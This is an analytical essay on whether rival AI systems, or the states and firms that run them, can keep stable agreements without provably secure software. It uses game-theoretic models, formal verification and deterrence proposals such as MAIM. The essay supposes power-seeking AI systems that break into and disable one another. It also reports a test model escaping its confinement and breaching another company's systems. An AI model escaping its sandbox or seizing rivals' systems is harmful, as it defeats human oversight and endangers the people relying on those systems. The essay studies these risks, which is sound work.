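# Whether Stable Coexistence of Rival AI Systems Requires Provable Security

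## The claim that coexistence needs provable security

Rival AI systems are AI systems whose goals, or whose owners' goals, conflict, and which no stronger authority reliably restrains. Suppose two of them have agreed not to attack each other, and neither has broken the agreement so far. Each runs on a very large body of software, and software of that size almost always contains flaws. Either system may already have found a flaw in the other's software that would let it seize or disable the other, and it would have good reason to keep the flaw secret. So each has to wonder whether the other has found such a flaw, and each knows that the other is wondering the same thing.

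One claim is that an agreement between rival AI systems can last only if each side has a mathematical proof that nobody can break into its systems. The claim concerns stable coexistence, a lasting condition in which no rival expects to gain by attacking or disabling another. The requirement is very demanding, since hardly any software now in use has such a proof. The fear of break-ins is realistic enough. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test found an unknown flaw in the software that confined it and broke into another AI company's systems.

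In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, so a careless routine for resetting passwords would qualify. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that closes one. RAND's 2017 study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines a zero-day as a vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a patch, and explains the name as a count of the days the vendor has known about the flaw. NIST's entry for *zero day attack* instead requires that the flaw was previously unknown. RAND's definition is more useful for two wary rivals, because a flaw that the victim learned of last week and has not yet fixed is as good to an attacker as a secret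 one. Developing a working exploit was quick even before AI could help, taking a median of 22 days in the RAND study.

A proof is a series of logical steps showing that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. In formal verification, a computer checks every step of a proof that a program meets its specification, which states precisely what the program must and must not do. Provable security is security that has been proved in this way. A proof covers every input that the assumptions allow, including those that engineers have not tested, which is why it appeals to people who fear an unknown flaw.

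### Two kinds of rival

The word "rival" covers two different situations. In one, competing companies or states run the models, and the parties to the agreement are human institutions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a country whose AI is so powerful that the country could easily overpower its neighbours, but which wants to reassure them that it will not. One obstacle is that nobody yet knows how countries could demonstrate to each other that their AI systems have certain properties. Companies fit the definition less neatly than states do, because two firms in the same country are subject to the same courts, which may be enough to make an agreement between them hold, however bad their software is.

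In the other situation the rivals are autonomous systems that pursue goals of their own. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study such systems in a draft on what they call the polarity problem: if AI systems that seek power come to exist, will one of them end up alone or will several survive? Their simplest model has two systems and turns on three lengths of time. The first system needs some time to prepare an attack (AT), the second needs some time to prepare a defence (DT), and the second also starts late, by a lag (LT). The first system ends up alone if

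AT < LT + DT.

If an attack takes ten days to prepare, a defence takes six, and the second system starts five days late, its defence is ready after eleven days and it loses. It would also lose if either the lag or the defence time alone were longer than the attack time. The first system therefore has the advantage in this model.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their model that the systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining and that a finished defence always works. The problem of coexistence arises when neither assumption holds. Two surviving systems with defences in place can then make a deal, but neither can be sure that its defence has no flaw.

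A breach may also do more damage to an autonomous system than to a state. If an enemy sabotages a state's model, the state still has an army, diplomats and people who can rebuild the model. An autonomous system that loses control of the machines it runs on may lose every means of responding. The case for demanding proof is therefore stronger for autonomous systems, although most practical work on AI agreements concerns states.

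### Where the idea comes from

In 2009 the cryptographer Wei Dai was pessimistic about using better computer security to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Dai pointed out that companies and governments already had strong reasons to protect their networks and spent billions on doing so, yet human attackers, including amateurs, still broke in frequently. Dai thought cryptography had worked relatively well, at least against humans, but that the rest of the field was in terrible shape, and saw little hope of substantial improvement in the next few decades. Dai was not discussing agreements between AI systems, but the later argument also relies on the point that strong motives and heavy spending had not produced confidence in computer security.

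A more hopeful view came from people associated with the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, an undated paper whose latest references are from 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann treat trustworthy computer security as a precondition for surviving other dangerous technologies. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that exceeds humans at all intellectual tasks. Even if the first AGI is perfectly contained, they say, knowledge of how to build others will spread, and somebody will release one. Released systems will often be able to find vulnerabilities in whatever they encounter and invent attacks. They argue that only the mechanisms other systems use to enforce agreed rules will then limit the released systems, and that any weakness in the computers running those mechanisms will also weaken the agreements.

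They propose formal security because, to the degree that a system is formally secure, "that security is independent of the intelligence of the attacker". Suppose there is a proof that no input can make a certain program write outside its own memory. An attacker can still look for a false assumption in the proof, but if the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, even a superhuman attacker cannot find an input that makes the program do this. Ordinary defences give no such guarantee, since a system that has survived attack by the best human hackers may still fail against a more capable rival AI.

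Peterson and colleagues allow that perfect security may be unattainable and that "adequate security" may have to do. Their best example is seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof, and they note that its security depends on an accurate model of the hardware underneath. They agree with Dai about how bad computer security was. On their account, most of the necessary techniques had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but trillions of dollars' worth of software had already been built on other foundations, and a security mechanism that cost even 3% more was unlikely to spread. Both judgements were mainly about cost, which AI may be changing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that AI coding agents could extend formal verification to many components for which it was previously too laborious.

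*Gaming the Future* (2022), a Foresight Institute book by the same three authors, develops their argument. It argues that enough force can break any physical wall, but that perfect boundaries are easy to make inside a computer. An ordinary processor can keep one program out of another's memory, and modern cryptography separates people who hold a key from people who don't in a way that seems close to perfect. Software is still insecure because programs have to work together, and programmers make holes in the boundaries to let them. The authors also hold that a perfect system can exist, but that nobody can ever be certain of having built one. Proof is strong evidence, and a failed attack by skilled testers is further evidence of a different kind.

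The summary of the updated version (Duettmann, 2024) states flatly that any desirable future will rely on computer security at every level, from the hardware to the user interface. This comes close to calling security necessary, but the book clearly does not treat it as sufficient. *Welcome New Players*, the Foresight Institute book's chapter on artificial intelligence, opens by arguing that long-term cooperation would be unsafe even if computer security had been achieved. A party that expects a competitor to become able to take over the world has a reason to strike first, and it can attack with missiles as well as code. Computer security also does not stop a party from gaining by behaving badly within its permissions, so the chapter calls for incentives and mutual monitoring as well. It also recommends that no single party grow too large relative to the rest.

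Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be disastrous for humanity, object on different grounds. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that there will be several comparable AI systems at all, since one might dominate, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They argue that even if AI systems did form a society with property rights and a rule of law, humans would not be safe, because the members would have no need to include anyone too weak to threaten them. An AI system could take from humans without damaging its reputation among its peers, just as nobody considers a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his own barn. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership in such a world to a city whose laws put mice in charge of the people who live there, and they predict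 that the arrangement would not last, even if no one could say when it would end.

If they are right, AI systems could achieve fully stable coexistence with little benefit to humans. That would limit how much provable security could do for humans, but it does not count against the claim that coexistence needs it, which concerns only what the rivals need from each other. They also suggest that AI systems might be able to inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can see that they are trustworthy. This does count against the claim, because a rival with that ability might not have to rely on the strength of its defenses.

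### The argument in five premises

None of these writers puts forward the whole argument that coexistence needs provable security. It can be assembled from five premises, most of which one or another of them holds in some form:

1. Without an enforcer, an agreement lasts only while keeping it pays each party better than breaking it.
2. A good exploit can make breaking it pay.
3. Short of proof, no rival can be confident enough that the others lack such an exploit.
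4. Proof can supply that confidence.
5. Nothing else can.

Critics of international agreements on AI already reason along the lines of premises 1 and 2. They object that states would have too great an incentive to defect in order to get ahead in an AI race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies, without disputing premise 1, that a well-designed agreement can reduce the benefit of defecting by making it hard for a defector to build a large lead. Anyone who doubts premise 2, which is only a claim about what an exploit can do, could make a similar reply. For example, a working exploit might not be worth using if the victim could restore its systems within an hour and retaliate within two.

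Premises 3 and 5 overlap, and the argument is clearer if they are read as covering different things. Premise 3 is best read as claiming that ordinary security practices, such as testing, patching, monitoring and hiring people to attack one's own systems, never give a rival enough confidence. Premise 5 then rules out everything else that might give confidence or make it unnecessary, such as deterrence, inspection by treaty, or the mutual mind-reading that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. Premise 5 is the most vulnerable of the five, since a single alternative that worked would refute it.

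Coexistence is stable only if no party expects to gain by attacking, so each party's security has to be visible to the others as well as real. If a company has a proof that its systems are secure but keeps it secret, a rival may still believe that an attack would succeed, and may launch one. Publishing the proof would help, because the rival could check it with its own tools. The rival would still need some reason to believe that the company's machines run the software the proof covers, which the proof itself cannot establish.

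A modest form of Premise 4 has respectable support. According to *AI Security Priorities*, formal verification can eliminate entire classes of vulnerabilities, whereas patching removes them one at a time. The paper says verification can also secure substantial portions of the vulnerable components, but cannot eliminate all risk. That may not satisfy a nervous rival, because an attacker needs only one way in and will naturally look for it among the unverified components.

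The claim that coexistence requires proof follows from premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. It doesn't depend on premise 4, because rivals may need proof whether or not proof is attainable. Someone who rejects premise 4 but accepts the rest must still accept the requirement, and so must conclude that stable coexistence is impossible.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes close to rejecting premise 4. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his case in numbered steps. Guaranteeing permanent safety from a superintelligence, he argues, would require writing the most complex program ever made without any bugs, and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, least of all for a system that modifies itself, which can always store some of its code outside the part being examined. Yampolskiy is writing about human control of AI, and he compares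 permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. Applied to rival AI systems, his argument would refute premise 4 if those systems needed certainty. But the premise requires only enough confidence, and how much is enough depends on what an attacker would gain by succeeding and lose by failing.

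## When an agreement between rivals is stable

Game theorists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, which is the condition in premise 1. Whether rival AI systems could have such an agreement depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and what a successful attack would do to the victim.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals each choose whether to keep an agreement or break it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, the one that breaks it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When they play only once, each does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both break it and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3.

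Repetition can change this. Suppose each rival keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then refuses to cooperate ever again. A rival that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, where it could have had a steady 3. How bad a trade that is depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a rival gives to the next round compared with the present one. As *Folk theorem perfect monitoring* works out for these payoffs, keeping the agreement pays if

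3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which is true whenever δ is at least ½. One can also read δ as the chance that there will be another round, so a rival that thinks the relationship will probably continue does well to behave. It matters that nobody knows which round will be the last. If they did, both would cheat in that round, which would leave them no reason to behave in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

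But the victim can retaliate only if it notices the breach and survives it, and a good exploit might prevent either. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. There is no sheriff to enforce a truce, so neither can believe the other's promise to keep one. Expecting to be neighbours for a long time doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. With the numbers above, a rival that eliminates the other and goes on collecting 5 every round does better than one that collects 3, no matter how patient it is.

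This is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deal to fighting, but at least one of them would have reason to break it, and both know this. The problem can arise even when neither side is mistaken about the other's motives.

A shot in the back is close to certain, which most attacks are not, and Fearon's more general version allows for this. Two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1. Let p_f be A's chance of winning a war if A strikes first, p_s its chance if B strikes first, and c_A and c_B what the war would cost each of them. A will leave B alone only if A's peacetime share is worth at least p_f − c_A, and B will leave A alone only if B's share is worth at least 1 − p_s − c_B. These demands add up to more than 1 when

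p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B,

and then no division of the prize keeps both from attacking. Say that whichever side strikes first wins 70% of the time. If war costs each side 0.1, each must have at least 0.6 to stay peaceful, and there isn't enough to go round. If war costs each side 0.25, each will settle for 0.45 and an even split is stable.

Exploits plausibly widen the gap between p_f and p_s, since whoever strikes first may disable the other side's means of striking back. Fearon says an offensive advantage creates a commitment problem only if it improves the attacker's odds of winning. Weapons that only reduce the attacker's losses and expenses narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, but they don't create the problem. Weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely can discourage war, because a state that cares mostly about survival will find fighting too dangerous.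 Exploits probably have all three effects to some degree.

Fearon also doubted that the extreme case, in which no deal at all is stable, explains actual wars. European leaders in July 1914 apparently thought that striking first gave a very large advantage, yet Fearon found no evidence that they reasoned that someone would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had been living at peace with the same weapons. It seems more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle. If exploits work the same way, premise 2 is true but weaker than it sounds.

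### Striking before the balance shifts

Fearon thought the more common danger was preventive attack, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can make any promise by the rising side ineffective.

Suppose two patient rivals share an income of 1 a year. Fighting would permanently destroy 20% of it and give the rest to the winner. Today each would have an even chance of winning, but from next year one of them, the rising rival, will have an 80% chance. If the declining rival attacks now, it can expect half of what is left, or 0.40 a year. If it waits, the rising rival can demand next year what it could then expect from a war, 80% of 0.80, which leaves the declining rival 0.36 a year from then on. The rising rival could hand over the whole of this year's income as a sweetener, but one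 good year does not make up for a permanent loss. A promise to go on sharing equally would solve the problem if anyone could enforce it. For very patient rivals, Powell's condition for an attack is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the coming change in the chance of winning and d is the share that fighting destroys. With d at 0.2, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If fighting would destroy half the income or more, no shift is large enough.

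Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, other states would see a project to build it as a threat to their existence. Those states might attack the project's data centres or chip factories before it was finished, using cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also argues that the risk of war in that period is significant, and attributes it more to commitment problems than to secrecy about capabilities.

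A rival that holds working exploits against a competitor will lose that leverage when the competitor moves to verified software. If it expects the move, it has a reason to use the exploits first. Coexistence could therefore be safe once both sides have verified their software, but most fragile during the transition. In Powell's model, what matters is the size and speed of a shift in power, so smaller steps would help, perhaps with both rivals verifying matching parts of their software on the same schedule. Fearon notes a precedent of sorts in classical European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were expected to allow others compensating gains.

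A finished proof would not remove the motive for preventive attack either, as the Foresight Institute paper recognises. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other is stronger, even if it does not expect to be attacked. A rival with unbreakable software would inspire the same fear if its economy were growing fast.

### Fear of a surprise attack

A rival might also attack simply because it fears being attacked. In the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen to two parties who both reason correctly. The version in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot for fear that the burglar is about to, the burglar may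 suspect this and shoot first, and the householder may suspect that the burglar suspects it.

This endless regress of each side fearing the other's fear adds less danger than one might expect. In Schelling's basic model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has a known probability P of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality. Peace is stable as long as P is below 1 − h for both sides. With h at 0.5, peace is stable if each side has a 20% chance of attacking for no good reason, but at 80% both attack. The fears do not gradually build on each other. If the basic danger is too small to justify attacking first, both sides can see that, and neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear.

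When warnings are unreliable, each side's fear increases the other's. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. A side that becomes more afraid will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then has reason to make its own system more sensitive. Rival AI systems could be very vulnerable to this, because a break-in for spying and one that begins an attack may look alike at first, and there may be very little time to tell them apart.

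Schelling also considers surprise attacks that can fail. If one succeeds only with probability Q, the limit on P becomes 1 − Qh. Suppose winning is worth more than peace, with h at 1.5. If surprise always works, the limit is below zero and peace is impossible. If it works half the time, the limit is 0.25, and peace can survive a fairly high risk of irrational attack. A side can therefore gain by making itself visibly worse at surprise attacks, or by paying for the other's defences. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it. AI rivals could do the equivalent by telling each other about the flaws they find in each other's software. That would reduce Q without bringing it to zero, which can be enough in this model.

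### How much risk an agreement can bear

A small model puts these pieces together. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Keeping the agreement is worth V to a rival. An attack succeeds with chance p and gains W; otherwise it costs L. The attack is worth pW − (1 − p)L on average, so keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

p ≤ (V + L)/(W + L).

The right-hand side is the stability threshold, the chance of a successful attack at which keeping an agreement and breaking it are worth the same. Below the threshold, keeping the agreement is worth more. If V is 100, W is 300 and L is 200, the threshold is 300/500, or 0.6. An attack with an even chance of success would be worth 50, half as much as peace.

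If the rival also believes there is a 0.3 chance that the other side will strike first and cause it a loss of 300, waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. Replacing V with −20 lowers the threshold to 180/500, or 0.36. The attack with an even chance of success, which was worse than waiting before, now looks better, even though neither side's software has become weaker. This assumes that striking first prevents the other side's strike, or that L already includes the harm from whatever the other side does next.

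A low p also limits this fear, because the other side's strike has to succeed too. Suppose both sides' attacks have the same chance p of success, and a failed attack does the victim no harm. Even a rival that is certain of being attacked then gets 100 − 400p by waiting and 500p − 200 by attacking first. Waiting is better as long as p is below one third, so in that range fear alone gives a calculating rival no reason to attack. Between one third and 0.6, peace is the best outcome for both but depends on each trusting the other to keep it. This resembles the "trust dilemma" that Katzke and Futerman see in the race to superintelligence, where states would prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. Above 0.6, attacking is better whatever the other side does.

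So premises 1 and 2 still hold, but they don't imply that p has to be zero. Stability requires that p be low and that the rivals believe it is low. This condition is weaker than provable security, though the rivals' belief may be harder to achieve than a low p.

In Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and might have won concessions by sharing what it knew, but explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan. Revealing an exploit carries the same risk in an extreme form, because a victim that learns of the flaw can patch it. A rival therefore can't easily prove that it has an exploit without losing it, and it can't easily prove that it has none.

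False beliefs might also lead a state to attack to stop a breakthrough that was never coming. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more for deterrence than the rival's actual progress. Inspection could correct some false beliefs, although Vaynman and Volpe, in the same collection, doubt that traditional arms control suits AI.

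### Large prizes and long periods

Someone who thinks coexistence needs proof can object that a threshold of 0.6 assumes modest stakes. If a successful attack brought lasting control over everyone else, W would be enormous. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 0.01 when W is 30,000 and about 0.001 when W is 300,000. Testing alone probably couldn't convince a nervous rival that its enemy's chance of success was below one in a thousand, so asking for a proof seems reasonable in that case.

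But a large prize lowers the threshold this far only if the attacker loses little by failing. If L is also 30,000, because a failed attacker can expect ruin, the threshold rises back to just over 0.5. An attack is most dangerous when nobody would notice its failure and the attacker would go on enjoying the agreement. Failing is then worth 100 to the attacker, the same as never having tried, so the threshold is zero and any chance of success makes the attack worthwhile. Mueller similarly argues that if attacking is cheap, there is little reason not to try even when the odds are tiny, and adds that some ways of attacking AI targets would require very small investments. How low p must be therefore depends heavily on whether the victim could detect a failed attack, retaliate or restore its systems from backups.

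An agreement is also more likely to break down the longer it has to last. If the chance of a breakdown is 1% each year, and the years are independent, the chance of a breakdown within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk over the century to 10%, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%. The risk also grows with the number of rivals. Ten rivals form 45 pairs, and if each pair has an independent 1% yearly risk of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict in a given year is about 36%.

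This is a good argument against settling for security that usually works, but it doesn't show that p must be close to zero, because the 1% is a different quantity. The p in the model is the chance that an attack would succeed if somebody tried one. If p is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, a sensible rival holds off year after year, so the 0.2 never accumulates. The risks that do accumulate are false alarms, reckless decisions, and discoveries that suddenly lift p above the threshold for one of the rivals. Proof of security could prevent many such discoveries but would do little to prevent recklessness.

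The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If it started at 1% and shrank by a twentieth each year, the total risk would never exceed about 18%, however long the agreement lasted. Rivals that kept improving their defences and warning systems might achieve a similar decline without proving their systems secure. But the risk might also grow if AI finds new flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

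### Commitment between AI powers

AI may change rivals' ability to make promises as well as their ability to attack. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that it either cannot go back on it or would lose by doing so. They warn that AI agents that behave reliably from day to day may still face extreme pressure to defect when the stakes are high. But an AI system might be able to bind itself in ways that people can't. For example, it could commit to erasing private information someone had revealed to it, whereas a human cannot forget at will.

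A system that can make its promises credible can also make its threats credible. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made retaliation more credible, but once triggered it would have left little chance of calling the launch off. Having a person in charge does not always help. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system. In the model above, automatic retaliation raises L, which makes attacking less attractive, but it also adds a risk of unprovoked attack, which makes waiting more dangerous. Rivals might also race to commit themselves first and end up bound to incompatible demands.

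Fearon's own chapter in the RAND collection contains little about commitment itself. Its main argument is that even very advanced AI is unlikely to give anyone a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at the same time, in thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon doesn't see how an AI could reliably estimate the chance of success, so a cautious attacker would have to worry about that uncertainty as well as the chance itself. Fearon considers a premeditated strike unlikely and is more concerned about each side's fear of the other during an intense crisis.

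The chapter's discussion of cyber attack comes close to reversing premise 3. If both sides may have penetrated each other's military systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, and Fearon suggests that this shared doubt could be "a mild force for peace". Hidden exploits would then discourage attackers as well as frighten defenders. The exception is a lopsided case in which one side can find and remove all the enemy's exploits while disabling the enemy's command systems. Fearon does not know whether that is realistic, but thinks it could greatly strengthen conventional attacks, at least for a while.

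Fearon's reassuring conclusion depends largely on nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, which companies don't have and autonomous AI systems might not have either. If a rival lacked such weapons, an attacker would face a higher p and a lower L than Fearon assumes, and the two would be much closer to the gunslingers' position.

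## Whether breaking into a rival would pay

According to premise 2, a good exploit can make breaking an agreement worthwhile. How much the attacker gains depends on what the exploit does to the victim. An attacker might copy a rival's files, shut down its data centres for a week, or leave it permanently unable to respond, and these would affect an agreement very differently.

### Theft, disruption and disablement

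Theft is the break-in most likely to benefit the attacker, since a failed attempt often goes unnoticed. It is also the least likely to end an agreement, since the victim keeps everything it had, including its means of retaliation. States have spied on each other through long periods of peace, and rival AI systems could likewise agree to stay out of each other's control systems without expecting spying to stop.

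Theft might even make a rivalry more stable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a trained model is a set of files, and that China could very likely steal an American one if it wanted to, which would keep it from falling far behind. Theft is more dangerous when it prepares for another kind of attack, such as copying the source code of a rival's command system to look for flaws.

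Disruption disables a system temporarily, so it benefits the attacker only if the attacker can use the time. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers an AI that disables a nuclear power's command and communications. The effect would be temporary, so the attacker would also have to physically destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems came back. If the break-in wrecked the weapons, the victim would probably rebuild them, though that could take much longer than restoring the systems.

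An exploit clearly makes it worthwhile to break an agreement only if it disables the victim before the victim can retaliate, and keeps it disabled. In the previous section's model, peace is worth 100, a successful attack gains W = 300, a failed one loses L = 200, and attacking is better than peace once the chance of success exceeds 0.6. Suppose W is 300 only if the victim never recovers, and the attacker ends up with 120 if it does. An attack from which the victim will recover then needs a chance of success above 300/320, or about 0.94. If the victim recovers so fast that the attacker ends up with less than 100, attacking is worse than peace even when the attack is certain to work.

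### Recovery as a substitute for prevention

A rival can protect itself by making a successful break-in nearly worthless, even if it can't make break-ins impossible. The easiest way is probably to keep offline copies. The owner of an AI model can store it on a disk in a vault, where no intruder can reach it over a network, and load it onto other machines after an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good version if someone corrupts it. They would lose some progress but could continue the project.

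Restoring a system from an offline copy also restores the flaw that let the attacker in, so the victim has to find and fix it before the attacker uses it again. An intruder who spent months inside the system before acting may also have tampered with the copies before the victim stored them offline.

Spreading the work over many sites and different kinds of software also helps. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, according to MIRI. Data centres with different hardware and operators would be harder to disable all at once, and their owners could cut the power when they noticed an attack spreading.

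Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling any one of a rival's command systems, and that attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of preventing retaliation is above 60%. If the rival has a single system, the attack is worthwhile. If the rival has three systems, any of which can retaliate, and the attacker's chances against them are independent, the chance of disabling all three is only 51%. The attack is then no longer worthwhile, even though none of the three systems is close to secure. But if all three run the same operating system, one flaw may let the attacker disable them all, and the chance of success rises back towards 80%.

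Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists hardening, concealment, redundancy and the capacity to rebuild among the ways to deter an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. The defender must pay for most of them in advance, and some would slow its own AI work. Mueller also warns that protecting most of an AI industry may achieve little, because an attacker can attack whatever remains unprotected. This seems a stronger objection to hardening than to preparing for recovery, since an attacker who finds the one undefended data centre gains little if twenty others can take over its work.

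Several RAND researchers now favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience is also a competitive advantage, because a country's long-run gain from AI is the benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. If so, rivals have a reason to invest in recovery even if they expect no attack.

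This assumes somebody is left to carry out the recovery. An autonomous AI system cannot restore itself from a backup once all its running copies have stopped, so it would need a trusted partner or some machines that no single exploit could reach.

### Retaliation that survives the attack

In nuclear strategy, a second-strike capability is the ability to absorb an enemy's best attack and still hit back. Submarines are the standard way to secure it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy describes finding them as searching for fairly small objects in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. A country that cannot find its rival's submarines cannot expect to attack first and escape retaliation.

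A second-strike capability can protect a country that is otherwise far weaker. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a great-power ally. Crises can still occur, but Fearon compares them to auctions rather than wrestling matches, because the outcome depends on which side will accept more nuclear risk as well as on which is stronger.

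In the model, the threat of retaliation affects both L and W. Heavier retaliation for a failed attack raises L. Raising L from 200 to 600 lifts the threshold from 0.6 to 700/900, or about 0.78. The threshold stays below 1 however large L becomes, so L does not deter an attacker who is certain of success. Retaliation that follows even a successful attack can deter such an attacker, because it reduces W. If the victim can still do 250 worth of damage after a successful break-in, W falls from 300 to 50, and peace is better at any odds.

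Retaliation is harder after a digital attack because the victim first has to work out who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. RAND ran an exercise four times, with different participants playing the president's advisers, about a massive cyberattack that the US government was struggling to attribute. The victim can make a good guess if there are only two rivals, but if there are ten, a third party could attack one rival in another's name and let them fight. Mueller notes that an attacker who expects to remain hidden is very difficult to deter with threats.

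Speed is the other difficulty. Radar and satellites can detect missiles in time for a government to react, but the first sign of a cyberattack may be that the systems for responding to it have stopped working.

An exploit held for retaliation is also less reliable than a submarine, because the enemy may already have patched the flaw, perhaps without knowing that anyone had found it. Even the prospect of a successful digital counterattack may not deter a state that is losing the race to advanced AI, since it might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in return for the same damage to the leader's. Mueller therefore argues that the defender would have to threaten more harm than a response in kind would cause, a threat the attacker may find harder to believe.

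Nuclear states can avoid most of these problems by keeping the systems they would retaliate with out of reach of software attacks. Fearon suggests isolating nuclear systems much more rigorously from outside networks, and protecting the radio links that must remain with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Premise 2 is therefore weak for such states, though not for rivals that can retaliate only with exploits.

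### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rivals stay able to break into each other, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of one it had built could destroy them. They expect any great power to sabotage a rival's project before either happens, perhaps starting with covert interference in training, then moving to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. Since every state can expect this, none should try to build superintelligence first.

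*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that for this to be stable, each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and be good enough at sabotage, and that states could deliberately improve both. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to make clear which projects would provoke an attack and how the states would escalate. They would leave data centres unhardened and put them in remote places, so that a strike need not kill civilians. Their main example of an intolerable project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves.

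MAIM reverses premise 2. Exploits enforce the agreement instead of undermining it, so a state that proved its data centres secure would remove that enforcement.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of a rival's progress to know when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips, computing power and data centres are visible but may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a strong model that it credited partly to better algorithms. A state might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. If each side also fears that the other is about to make such a mistake, both have a reason to attack first. MIRI adds that the plan is partly circular, because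 states are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage but can't make a precise threat until they can see what they are threatening.

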